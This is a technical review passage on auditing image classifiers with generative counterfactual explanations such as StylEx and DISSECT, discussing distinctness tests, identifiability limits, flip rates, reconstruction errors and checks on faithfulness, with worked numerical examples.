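In the naming task, a different group of viewers described the most prominent change in up to four words. All but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that every viewer used, and only two coordinates had the same most common word. With the older method, fewer than half of the coordinates had a word that every viewer used, and two pairs of coordinates had the same most common word.

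Counting words is a rough measure. The supplement treats "eye" and "pupil" as the same word for a coordinate that changes a cat's pupils; otherwise, the five viewers would not have agreed. The same word can also describe different changes, such as a rounder eye and a wider one.

Agreement was lower in the replication, where 30 people named each change. "Mustache" appeared in 93% of the descriptions of one coordinate, and "glasses" and "eyebrow" each appeared in 90% for two others. For the coordinate that changes skin color, the most common words were "bright" (37%), "skin" (30%) and "light" (27%). Van de Geijn and colleagues call this the only coordinate without a majority word, although their table also gives only 30% for "tooth". The skin coordinate is probably the one that StylEx ranks first for perceived age, so the strongest cue may have been among the hardest to name.

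### Three tests with planted cues

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on data in which they had planted the cues. The simplest test used computer-drawn pictures of an object in a room. They trained a classifier to recognize "correctly colored" pictures, which had a red object or a cyan floor. When set to find two concepts, DISSECT found one that turned the floor cyan and one that turned the object red. EPE-mod, the version without the disentangler, found the same change twice.

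The next test used more than 2,600 generated images of skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was asymmetrical, had a jagged border or more than one color, or was too large for a square of 40 by 40 pixels. Surgical markings were not part of the rule but appeared more often beside melanomas. DISSECT's five concepts changed color, diameter, symmetry, border, and a mixture of surgical markings and color. EPE-mod's concepts again all made the same change, which only vaguely resembled the real signs.

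The last test used photographs of celebrities. In the training data for a smile classifier, every smiling person had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair without bangs. One of DISSECT's concepts mainly turned the hair blond, while the other added bangs without changing the color. EPE-mod's two concepts again made the same change.

To measure distinctness, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a new network after DISSECT was trained. Its task was to identify which concept had produced an edit, given the original and edited images. They trained it on 75% of the sample pairs and tested it on the rest. In the table, precision is the share of the network's predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of edits for which it identified the right concept.

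| Test | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | EPE-mod | 45.3% | 49.6% | 30.3% |
| Colored shapes | DISSECT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | EPE-mod | 85.1% | 71.1% | 0.7% |
| Skin lesions | DISSECT | 96.0% | 96.5% | 74.6% |
| Smiles | EPE-mod | 18.7% | 50.0% | 15.2% |
| Smiles | DISSECT | 95.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% |

The network must be able to answer "neither" as well as name one of the two concepts, since precision and recall would be equal if it had to choose exactly one for every pair. It can therefore score below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. On the smiles, EPE-mod's precision of 50% and recall of 15.2% mean that out of 1,000 edits, the network named the right concept for 152 and the wrong one for about as many. It answered "neither" for the remaining 700 or so, which also count as errors. The rest of the 18.7% could come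 from unchanged images, for which "neither" is correct.

The accuracy on skin lesions is misleading in the other direction. With five concepts, a network that answers "no" to each of them is right about 80% of the time. This may be why CSVAE, the autoencoder with two groups of latent dimensions, also scored 85.1% with a recall of zero. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not give their formula for accuracy, and counting each yes-or-no answer separately would give EPE-mod about 50% on smiles, which does not match the smile results. Recall is the better comparison for the lesions. DISSECT's recall was 74.6%, against 0.7% for EPE-mod, but the network still failed to identify about a quarter of DISSECT's edits.

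Concepts that score high for distinctness may still have no effect on the classifier, or may overlap. On the colored shapes, the modified autoencoder β-TCVAE also scored 100% for distinctness, yet the classifier recognized none of the edits meant to look correctly colored. On the skin lesions, two of DISSECT's five concepts overlap, since both change the color.

### Changing the weight of the disentangler

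Ghandeharioun and colleagues also varied the weight of the disentangler loss on the face photographs and left the other settings unchanged. They measured distinctness, the correlation between the requested and actual probabilities, and how accurately a trained detector could tell real images from generated ones. An accuracy of 50% means the detector could not tell them apart.

| Weight | Distinctness accuracy | Correlation with the request | Detector accuracy |
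|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (EPE-mod) | 18.7% | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| 0.01 | 36.1% | 0.81 | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.87 | 49.6% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 0.82 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 49.2% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 0.04 | 98.3% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 0.21 | 99.7% |

At weights up to 2, the disentangler made the concepts distinct and barely worsened the other measures. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that DISSECT's concepts are distinct because of the disentangler. At a weight of 10, distinctness stayed at 96% even though the other two measures collapsed. Choosing the weight by distinctness alone would mean picking 100, one of the two settings that ruined the images.

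### Differences that only a network can see

The results at high weights support an objection to the network test. A network can tell edits apart by traces that mean nothing to a person. Suppose two concepts darken the mole in the same way, but concept 2 also brightens one corner of the image by one level out of 256. Nobody would notice, but the disentangler could learn to recognize concept 2 by that corner, and training would reward the generator for keeping the mark. The network that measures distinctness trains separately, but on images from the same generator, so it could learn to rely on the same mark.

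Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a smaller generator that scored 99.98% for distinctness, higher than the standard one, although the detector could tell the generated images from real ones with 99% accuracy. A generator can apparently score high on distinctness even when its images are poor.

The differences are easy to see in the published examples, such as a cyan floor versus a red object, or bangs versus blond hair. Hidden traces therefore probably do not explain DISSECT's results on these data, but the examples cover only a few images, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that they did no study with people. Running StylEx's matching task on DISSECT's concepts would be a direct test. An easier check would be to blur the images slightly or add noise before giving them to the network. If the score then fell to chance, the network had probably been relying on faint traces.

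### What theory rules out

A deeper objection is that no method is guaranteed to separate the properties of images without labels or further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose two or more independent factors z generate the images. Then infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, while making every number in f(z) depend on every factor in z. A generator that takes f(z) as its code can produce the same images with the same probabilities, so the images alone don't determine whether z or f(z) is the separated code.

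The mixed generator in the earlier StylEx example, in which each coordinate changes both the darkness of the mole and the amount of ink, is a simple case. If darkness, s₁, and ink, s₂, are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, then so are

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

A generator with t₁ and t₂ as its settings therefore fits the photographs exactly as well as one with separate settings for darkness and ink. The argument also works for other distributions, because one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, mix the factors in this way, and convert the results back.

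*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the problem remains even with infinite data, so more photographs would not help.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, using six methods, six settings for each, seven datasets and 50 random starting points. The starting point and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the models that separated the factors well without knowing the true factors. This is a concern for DISSECT, whose weight sweep gives one result for each weight. An auditor could train the generator several times to check whether the same concepts come back.

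The theorem does not rule out methods that work in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that real images may have structure that a method can exploit if its built-in assumptions fit both the model and the data. StyleGAN2's design may build in suitable assumptions, since its style coordinates separate many attributes without labels. The large experiment covered only autoencoders on simple images, so its results may not apply to StyleGAN2.

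The supplement to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues) mentions another such assumption, that different settings of a generator change the image in perpendicular directions. Suppose darkening the mole changes the pixels by a vector of length 3, and adding ink changes other pixels by a vector of length 1. These vectors are perpendicular because they involve different pixels. The mixed settings t₁ and t₂ would change the image by the sum and the difference of the two vectors, each divided by √2. Their dot product is (3² − 1²)/2 = 4, not zero, so the assumption favors the separated generator. However, the darkness of a mole and its color involve the same pixels, so their vectors need not be perpendicular, and the assumption could favor a mixture of those two cues.

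Ghandeharioun and colleagues reply instead that the classifier's probability and gradient act as weak supervision. This supervision narrows the possibilities, but not to one. If the melanoma logit is darkness plus ink, changing t₂ doesn't affect it, so DISSECT would reject t₂ as a concept. But concept 1 could add 2 units of darkness and 1 of ink, while concept 2 could add 1 of darkness and 2 of ink. Both raise the logit by 3, and a network can tell them apart.

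The DISSECT tests made it easier to find distinct cues because, in all three, one planted cue was enough for the label: a red object or a cyan floor; any one of the four signs of melanoma; blond hair or bangs. A concept could therefore reach its target by changing a single cue. The reverse direction of the shapes test was harder, because a picture with both a red object and a cyan floor stops being "correctly colored" only if both colors change. Each of DISSECT's concepts in that direction changed both colors, one to dark orange and lime and the other to violet and magenta, so the concepts were distinguishable but did not correspond to separate cues. A classifier that adds up many weak cues could cause the same difficulty in both directions, and none of the three tests was designed to check this.

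Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite findings that it may become possible to separate concepts if some images have labels, or if one knows how many factors differ between two images. An auditor could label a few hundred photographs for ink, darkness and border shape and check which concepts match which labels. Like searching StyleSpace by examples, this works only for cues the auditor already suspects.

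### Cues that always occur together

If every dark mole in the data has ink beside it and no pale mole does, the discriminator can easily learn to reject an image of a pale mole with ink as fake. This pushes the generator to change both cues at once. The classifier might use only the ink, only the darkness, or both, and the photographs are not enough to determine which.

In the smile test, each smiling person had blond hair or bangs, so the data could include blond people without bangs and dark-haired people with bangs. The test shows that DISSECT can separate two cues that both correlate with the label, but not whether it can separate cues that always occur together.

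The best remedy is probably to change the generator's training images. The auditor can add photographs from another clinic, including ones with ink beside pale moles. These photographs don't need diagnoses, because the classifier stays fixed and supplies its own outputs. If no such photographs exist, the auditor could photograph some lesions with and without ink, as the dermatologists did in the original study of surgical markings, but this again requires the auditor to suspect the ink. If neither option is possible, the auditor should treat the two cues as one finding and not attribute the effect to either one alone.

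### Testing whether two cues interact

Whether the classifier uses two cues separately is something an auditor can measure with the generator. For an image x, let x_a be the version with coordinate a changed, x_b the version with coordinate b changed, and x_ab the version with both changes. With C for the logit, the interaction is

I = C(x_ab) − C(x_a) − C(x_b) + C(x).

If the two effects are additive, I is zero. *Explaining in Style* makes joint edits, such as the three changes to a sick leaf, but does not report the interactions between them.

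The interaction between two changes has to be calculated in logits. If each change adds 2 logits to an image that starts at 50%, each alone raises the probability by 38 points, but together they raise it by only 48. There would appear to be an interaction of −28 points if it were calculated in probabilities.

Some invented cases show how to read the result:

| Case | a alone | b alone | Both | Interaction |
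|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness and ink have separate effects | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ink counts only on a dark mole | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | +2.8 |
| A red object or a cyan floor is enough | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Both coordinates darken the mole, and the effect levels off | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Both coordinates darken the mole, and the effect does not level off | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Duplicate cues can produce an interaction of zero, so a zero does not prove that two cues are different. A negative interaction could come from duplicates or from two different cues that can replace each other. The auditor therefore has to combine the interaction calculation with the matching task. If viewers can tell two changes apart and the interaction is close to zero on most images, the coordinates probably correspond to separate cues. If the interaction is large and positive, the auditor should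 report the cues together, for example as "ink on a dark mole".

Interactions of opposite signs can cancel in an average over all images, so it is better to look at the whole range of values. The generator can also create an apparent interaction if the joint edit adds something that neither single edit contains. To check for this, the auditor can apply the same formula to the pixels, x_ab − x_a − x_b + x. If the result is nearly blank, the joint edit is close to the sum of the two single edits, and the interaction more likely comes from the classifier.

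The test requires few edited images when the list of coordinates is short. Ten coordinates form 45 pairs, so each photograph needs 10 single edits and 45 joint edits, or 55,000 edited images for 1,000 photographs. That is less than 1% of the images that searching all 5,760 coordinates with AttFind requires.

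## Are the top-ranked coordinates enough to flip the decision?

*Explaining in Style* tests sufficiency on six of the seven classifiers, all except the one for bird species. For each classifier, the researchers took 1,000 random images, changed up to ten of the top-ranked coordinates and counted the images whose classification flipped. An image apparently counts if its label differs from the original after any number of changes from one to ten, even if three changes flip the label and ten restore it.

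### Search or training?

The researchers compared StylEx with two simpler setups that both used a generator trained without the classifier. One selected the coordinates with Wu and colleagues' method and the other with AttFind.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' method | AttFind without classifier training | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
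| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search. Switching to AttFind adds 68 percentage points for gender and 76 for age, while training the generator with the classifier adds only 0.5 and 0.9. With 1,000 images, a rate of 83% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so both smaller gains could be due to chance. A face generator probably has to learn glasses, hair and skin texture anyway to produce realistic faces.

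On retinas, the whole gain comes from training with the classifier, because the generator trained without it drew only healthy eyes. AttFind had no signs of disease to find in those images, so the 0% doesn't measure how well it searches. On leaves, AttFind adds 44 points and classifier training adds another 33. Classifier training matters more on wild cats, where it adds 48 points and AttFind adds 7.

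These gains depend on which of the two parts one adds first. The researchers did not try Wu and colleagues' method on a generator trained with the classifier, so the table doesn't show how much that training would help without AttFind.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues also measured sufficiency in their replication and found that the attributes could flip decisions. They caution that their results are not directly comparable with the originals, because their images had much lower resolution and quality.

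### Why cats and dogs need 40 coordinates

Changing ten coordinates with full StylEx flips the classifier's decision on only 25% of the cat and dog images, but changing 40 flips it on 94%. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the large visual differences between the two classes. Suppose a cat image has a logit of −8 for "dog" and each coordinate adds 0.5. Ten changes bring the logit to −3, so the image is still classified as a cat, and it takes 17 changes to flip the decision.

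A low score suggests that the evidence is spread over many coordinates or that the generator can't draw an important cue. For cats and dogs, the 94% result favors the first explanation. Higher confidence alone wouldn't make the classifier harder to flip, because doubling all its logits would double both the distance to the decision boundary and the effect of every coordinate.

Forty changes are hard for a person to review, however, and van der Vleuten and colleagues found that image quality falls as the number of changes grows. *Explaining in Style* does not report how realistic the animals look after 40 changes. The flip rate for each number of coordinates, starting at one, would help an auditor. If a single coordinate that adds ink flips many moles to "melanoma", that matters more than a high flip rate for ten coordinates together.

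### Sufficient, necessary or common

A cue that can flip a decision may not be necessary for the decisions the classifier already makes. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define the two properties as separate probabilities. For a cue A that is present (1) or absent (0) and a classifier output Y,

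sufficiency = P(Y becomes 1 when A is set to 1, given that A = 0 and Y = 0)

necessity = P(Y becomes 0 when A is set to 0, given that A = 1 and Y = 1).

This definition is narrower than StylEx's, which pools flips in both directions and changes several coordinates. An example with 1,000 invented photographs and two classifiers shows how the two probabilities can differ. One classifier outputs "melanoma" if the mole is dark or has ink beside it, and the other does so only if both are true.

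| Photographs | Number | "Dark or ink" classifier | "Dark and ink" classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale mole, no ink | 700 | Benign | Benign |
| Dark mole, no ink | 200 | Melanoma | Benign |
| Pale mole, ink | 40 | Melanoma | Benign |
| Dark mole, ink | 60 | Melanoma | Melanoma |

With the "dark or ink" classifier, adding ink flips all 700 benign photographs, so ink's sufficiency is 100%. Removing ink flips only 40 of the 100 melanoma decisions for photographs with ink, so its necessity is 40%. With the "dark and ink" classifier, adding ink flips 200 of the 900 benign photographs without ink, or 22%, but removing it flips all 60 melanoma decisions.

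Ink can have a high sufficiency without being the main cue in real photographs. For the "dark or ink" classifier, adding ink and darkening a pale mole both have a sufficiency of 100%, so an auditor who reported only sufficiency would rank the two cues equally. But of the 300 melanoma decisions, making the mole pale would reverse 200, while removing the ink would reverse only 40.

Alipour and colleagues estimated the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They generated 200 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier, then trained a small network to change one of six labeled attributes by shifting the latent codes. They first checked the scores on a simple model with known weights. Attributes that lowered the model's output, such as baldness, scored high for necessity when increased, and attributes that raised it, such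 as heavy makeup, scored high for sufficiency.

Adding a mustache was one of the edits most likely to make the actual classifier drop the "attractive" label, but removing one was not among the edits most likely to make it add the label. This may be because few of the faces without the label had a mustache. The edits also changed other attributes, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate these effects well. Some of the effect of makeup, for example, could come from a change in apparent gender.

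An auditor using StylEx could test whether the ink coordinate is necessary by taking images the classifier labels melanoma and setting that coordinate to its usual value in photographs without ink. To test the whole list, the auditor could hold the top ten coordinates fixed and search the rest for changes that flip the decision. If other coordinates also flip most decisions, the top ten are sufficient but not necessary.

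### Larger steps flip more images

The flip rate also depends on how far each coordinate moves, and *Explaining in Style* does not give the step size for its test. Suppose one coordinate darkens the center of a mole and raises the melanoma logit by 0.3 per standard deviation. Five benign images need increases of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 logits to be classified as melanoma. Moving the coordinate two standard deviations would flip one of the five images, while moving it eight would flip three.

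| Step, in standard deviations | Logits added | Images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 100% |

The auditor learns from every row that a darker center raises the score by 0.3 logits per standard deviation. Larger steps raise the flip rate but reveal nothing more about the classifier, and they produce moles unlike any in the photographs. Changing many coordinates at once can also raise the flip rate. Ten coordinates, each as weak as this one and moved by four standard deviations, would together add 12 logits and flip all five images.

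A useful control would be to change ten random coordinates by the same amount. If this flipped the decision for half of the images, a 90% flip rate for the top ten would be less impressive. The coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method are a partial control. Changing them flipped the decision for at most 17% of the images, so if the step sizes were comparable, large changes alone do not explain StylEx's results.

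The chest X-ray results from Atad and colleagues have the same gap. Their search flipped the classifier's decision on more than 90% of the X-rays for each disease, using a fixed step of 10 along each direction, but they report neither how far the edited X-rays were from the originals nor a general measure of realism.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* argues that any fixed step factor is too weak for some images and pushes others outside the data. Its method instead records the lowest and highest value of each component over a validation set and moves the component to one of these limits. If a component equals 1 in photographs with ink and 0 elsewhere, the method changes it from 0 to exactly 1, even if ink is rare, as long as the validation set contains at least one photograph with ink. The limits apply to each component separately, so a combination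 of extreme values could still produce an unrealistic image.

The method then counts verified flips, a stricter measure. A flip is verified only if the original classifier changes its answer on the finished image and an encoder confirms that the intended component moved in the requested direction. In a test with a classifier of freight and passenger rail cars, a direction that added or removed a view down the tracks produced 40 verified flips.

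The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier to rely less on the tracks. Its average accuracy across groups of photographs with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The tracks could flip decisions, but relying on them seems to have reduced the classifier's accuracy on real photographs only slightly.

### Flips caused by the reconstruction

StylEx edits a rebuilt image, not the photograph itself, so errors in rebuilding can distort the flip rate. If x is the photograph, x′ the rebuilt image and x̃ the edited one, the total change in the logit is

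C(x̃) − C(x) = [C(x̃) − C(x′)] + [C(x′) − C(x)].

The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the reconstruction error. If a photograph has a melanoma logit of −0.5 and its reconstruction has a logit of +0.3, the classification has flipped before any coordinate is changed.

The retinal results suggest that the StylEx team did not count such cases. When trained without the classifier, the generator rebuilt diseased eyes as healthy ones. Each of these eyes would have counted as a flip if compared with its original photograph, but the table gives 0%. The team therefore probably compared the edited images with the rebuilt ones, unless the test included only healthy eyes.

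That comparison removes the reconstruction error from the count, but the result still applies to the reconstruction rather than the original photograph. If a photograph has a logit of −3 and its reconstruction −1, an edit that raises the logit by 1.2 flips the reconstruction's classification but would probably not have flipped the photograph's. An auditor should report how many photographs keep their classification when reconstructed, and how much their logits change.

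Small differences in software may matter too. Van de Geijn and colleagues found that one face had a probability of 17% in the original article but 39% when they ran the published classifier, a difference of 1.1 logits. An edit that adds 0.5 logits would flip the decision from 39% but not from 17%.

### How DISSECT measures influence

StylEx changes a coordinate and measures how much the classifier's output changes. DISSECT instead starts with a target output, and its generator determines how much the image changes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore measure influence by how closely the classifier's probability matches the target, and report the correlation, mean squared error and Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

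They also replace the test photographs with edited images and check whether the classifier puts them in the intended class. The last column below gives the share of edits intended for the positive class that the classifier assigned to it. This differs from a flip rate because some original images may already have been in that class.

| Test | Method | Correlation | Mean squared error | Reached the positive class |
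|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | CSVAE | 0.3 | 0.28 | 29.3% |
| Colored shapes | Progressive exaggeration | 0.8 | 0.09 | 96.7% |
| Colored shapes | DISSECT | 0.8 | 0.08 | 97.5% |
| Skin lesions | CSVAE | 0.25 | 0.12 | 5.2% |
| Skin lesions | Progressive exaggeration | 0.87 | 0.03 | 86.9% |
| Skin lesions | DISSECT | 0.92 | 0.02 | 91.1% |
| Smiles | CSVAE | 0.00 | 0.284 | 34.1% |
| Smiles | Progressive exaggeration | 0.85 | 0.060 | 98.5% |
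| Smiles | DISSECT | 0.84 | 0.047 | 98.5% |

DISSECT controls the classifier about as well as progressive exaggeration, even though it has to do so through several concepts. CSVAE, the autoencoder that uses only the classifier's predictions, does much worse.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also scored each concept separately so that users could rank them. On the skin lesions, the correlations were 0.91 for color, 0.90 for diameter, 0.94 for asymmetry, 0.93 for the border and 0.92 for the concept combining surgical markings with color. They attribute the similar scores to their experiments' symmetric design. But the markings were not part of the rule that defined melanoma, so symmetry does not fully explain why that concept scored as high as the real signs.

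A more likely reason is that every concept has to reach the same target probabilities, so the generator can make up for a weak cue with a larger change or a second cue. The size of the change might therefore rank DISSECT's concepts better. If either a small ink mark or a complete change of color is enough to raise the probability to 0.9, the classifier is probably more sensitive to the ink. Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not report the size of these changes.

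Their influence scores are also a poor indicator of realism. The smaller generator, whose images were easy to detect as fake, still had a correlation of 0.82 on faces, nearly as high as the standard generator's 0.84.

### Flip rates with distance and realism

More recent work often reports flip rates together with separate measures of image quality. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses the flip rate to measure whether an edit works and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) to measure realism. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the two sets of features by their means μ and covariances Σ:

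FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)).

An edited photograph shares most of its content with the original, which can make the FID look better than it should. A variant called sFID splits the images into two halves, compares the edits from each half with the originals from the other, and averages the two results. Both scores are computed over whole sets of images, so a few badly distorted moles could go unnoticed.

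*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports the flip rate alongside FID, sFID and LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that StylEx uses in training. On photographs of celebrities, its method had the highest flip rate while making relatively small changes. Reporting all four measures makes it harder for a method to score well just by making larger edits, although a low LPIPS doesn't rule out adversarial changes that people don't notice.

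In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the tradeoff directly. Their method moves an image's latent code toward another class in small steps. They applied it to 1,024 faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN2, using a classifier that distinguished smiling from non-smiling faces.

| Number of steps | Reached the target class | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
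| 5 | 70.6% | 0.149 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.171 |
| 15 | 98.2% | 0.176 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.180 |

Even the 20-step edits stayed much closer to their originals than two random faces are to each other (an average distance of 0.555). Going from five steps to ten raised the success rate by 25 points and the distance by 0.022. The next ten steps raised the success rate from 95.7% to 99.3% and the distance by another 0.009. An auditor who saw only the success rates would prefer 20 steps without knowing that this setting changes the faces more.

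Cao and colleagues also compared their method, LeapFactual, with two older approaches on handwritten digits. Searching a fixed generator reached the target class in 82.8% of cases, while a generator conditioned on the classifier reached it in 94.2%. This difference is consistent with the advantage of classifier training in StylEx. The conditioned generator preserved the digits' thickness and slant better but changed their area and length slightly more. LeapFactual reached the target class in 98.7% of cases and distorted the digits less than either older approach on all six measures of shape.

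An image that flips the decision after a small edit may still not look like a real example of the target class. Cao and colleagues edited photographs of galaxies until a weak classifier changed its answer, then added the edited images to its training data under their new labels. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. When they pushed the edits further into the target class, accuracy rose to 82.4%. The first edited images had crossed the classifier's boundary without reliably acquiring the features of the new galaxy type. Such images can still help an audit, because they show where the classifier's boundary differs from the true one.

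## Do the edited images reflect the classifier or the generator?

An edit that flips a decision proves only that the classifier responded to something in the edited image. Suppose a generator adds glasses to a face and the classifier's logit for "old" rises by 2. A viewer will attribute the rise to the glasses, but the edit may also have grayed the hair slightly, and the hair may account for most of the rise. An edit is faithful if the classifier responded to the change that a person sees.

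*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* defines an edit as faithful if the edited image is realistic, similar realistic images also get the new label, and the edit runs perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly, because images have too many dimensions and the set of realistic images is unknown, so auditors have to use indirect tests, each of which catches only some errors.

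### Side effects that the classifier ignores

Properties that occur together in photographs often change together in edits. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports this for diffusion models used to change one facial attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". Stronger guidance, which makes the edited image match the requested attribute more closely, also amplified attributes that should have stayed the same. The paper's proposed method substantially reduced these side effects.

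A classifier may ignore a property that correlates strongly with the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) edited faces to lower one attribute classifier's score, then ran the edited faces through other attribute classifiers. "Male" and "big nose" were correlated in both the training labels and the classifiers' predictions, but edits to lower one score hardly changed the other. A generator trained on the labels might well have changed both attributes, and a viewer could then wrongly conclude that the nose classifier relies on gender.

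The most direct check is to make the same change to real photographs without the generator. An auditor could photograph people with and without glasses, as the dermatologists did with surgical ink, or paste glasses onto existing portraits. If the generator's edit adds 2 logits and real glasses add only 0.3, most of the effect probably comes from other changes the generator made. Pasting can leave sharp edges that affect the classifier, so the auditor should also paste an irrelevant object of similar size for comparison.

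For properties that can't be pasted into an image, such as a different age or skin color, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes a way to hold other attributes constant. The researchers asked people to label 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2 and trained linear models to predict the labeled attributes from the generator's codes. They used these models to produce 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin color, hair length and gender but otherwise stayed much the same. The method controls only for the labeled attributes.

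An easier check compares two opposing edits of the same image, one that raises the score and one that lowers it. Blur and other reconstruction errors appear in both, so they largely cancel. An audit of dermatology classifiers had to correct for such irrelevant changes. However, the comparison doesn't cancel changes in a property that correlates with the label. If older people in the training photographs have grayer hair, one edit may gray the hair and the other darken it, even if the classifier doesn't use hair color.

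### A hidden pattern beside the visible change

The score may also change because of a pattern that people can't see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found such patterns in images from CycleGAN, whose training requires a second generator to restore the original image from the generated one. The generated images contained the information needed for this in a nearly imperceptible, high-frequency signal. The paper argues that this training procedure resembles training a generator of adversarial examples.

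Progressive exaggeration and DISSECT also penalize edits that can't be reversed, and an invisible pattern could satisfy their classifier loss just as well as a visible change. Reversal is also a weaker test for side effects, because an edited image could contain a hidden record of the original. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* reverses its edits and looks for differences from the original, so it could miss side effects in such an image.

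*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes CycleGAN's hidden signal with a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and discards fine detail. An auditor could filter both the original and the edited image, then compare the classifier's scores again. If the difference in scores disappears, a hidden pattern probably caused it, although the classifier might instead rely on real fine detail, such as the texture of a mole.

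Another test is to score the edits with a second classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. They then counted how many of the edits that flipped the first network's prediction also flipped the second's. Adding a real smile should affect both networks, while an adversarial pattern often affects only one.

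They tried this on two smile classifiers, one of which was trained on photographs where a copyright tag in the corner correlated with smiling. All four methods in the table, including their own, SCE, use diffusion models.

| Method | Flipped, no tag | Carried over, no tag | Flipped, with tag | Carried over, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
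| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

With the tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over, which is about 11% of all attempts. DiME would rank just behind SCE on flip rate alone.

The test may favor SCE, which itself searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. But SCE's edits were also more useful for repairing the classifier. Bender and colleagues gave the edits to a simulated user who knew the correct labels, retrained the classifier on the results, and tested it on photographs in which the tag no longer correlated with smiling. Retraining with SCE's edits eliminated 69.6% of the errors, compared with 3.0% for DiME's.

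Retraining can help simply because it adds images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this with a "random teacher" that accepts or discards edits at random. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of removing shortcuts and found that retraining on counterfactual images improved generalization most consistently.

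An edit that flips the first network's decision but not the second's could still accurately show what the first responds to. If the tag and the smile nearly always occur together, the second network could imitate the first by using the smile, even if the first uses the tag. Removing the tag would then affect only the first network.

### Cues that the generator cannot draw

An edit can't reveal a cue that the generator has lost. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, measured this loss on chest X-rays. Their method compresses an X-ray into a code with an autoencoder, then edits the image by shifting the code along the classifier's gradient. When they rebuilt X-rays without editing them, the predicted probability of disease fell by an average of 0.12 for patients with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. One classifier's average prediction for patients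 with fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

A larger code gave more accurate reconstructions but not better explanations. The rebuilt X-rays lost details such as the ribs when the code was too small, but when it was too large, the edits became scattered spots that did not clearly change the disease.

A generator is most likely to fail to reproduce small cues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes classifiers whose heatmaps often highlighted arrows, other annotations, and laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. The markers looked different in the COVID-19 images than in the others. A generator might smudge or omit them, and its edits would then show only changes in the lungs.

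An auditor can find what the generator leaves out by comparing each image with its unedited reconstruction, as *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* did for scenes. If a marker is missing from an X-ray's reconstruction, the auditor can cover that marker in the original and see whether the classifier's score changes.

### A bias shared by both networks

The generator and the classifier often learn from the same photographs. If most melanoma photographs contain ink, the discriminator alone can cause the generator to add ink, even if the classifier doesn't use it.

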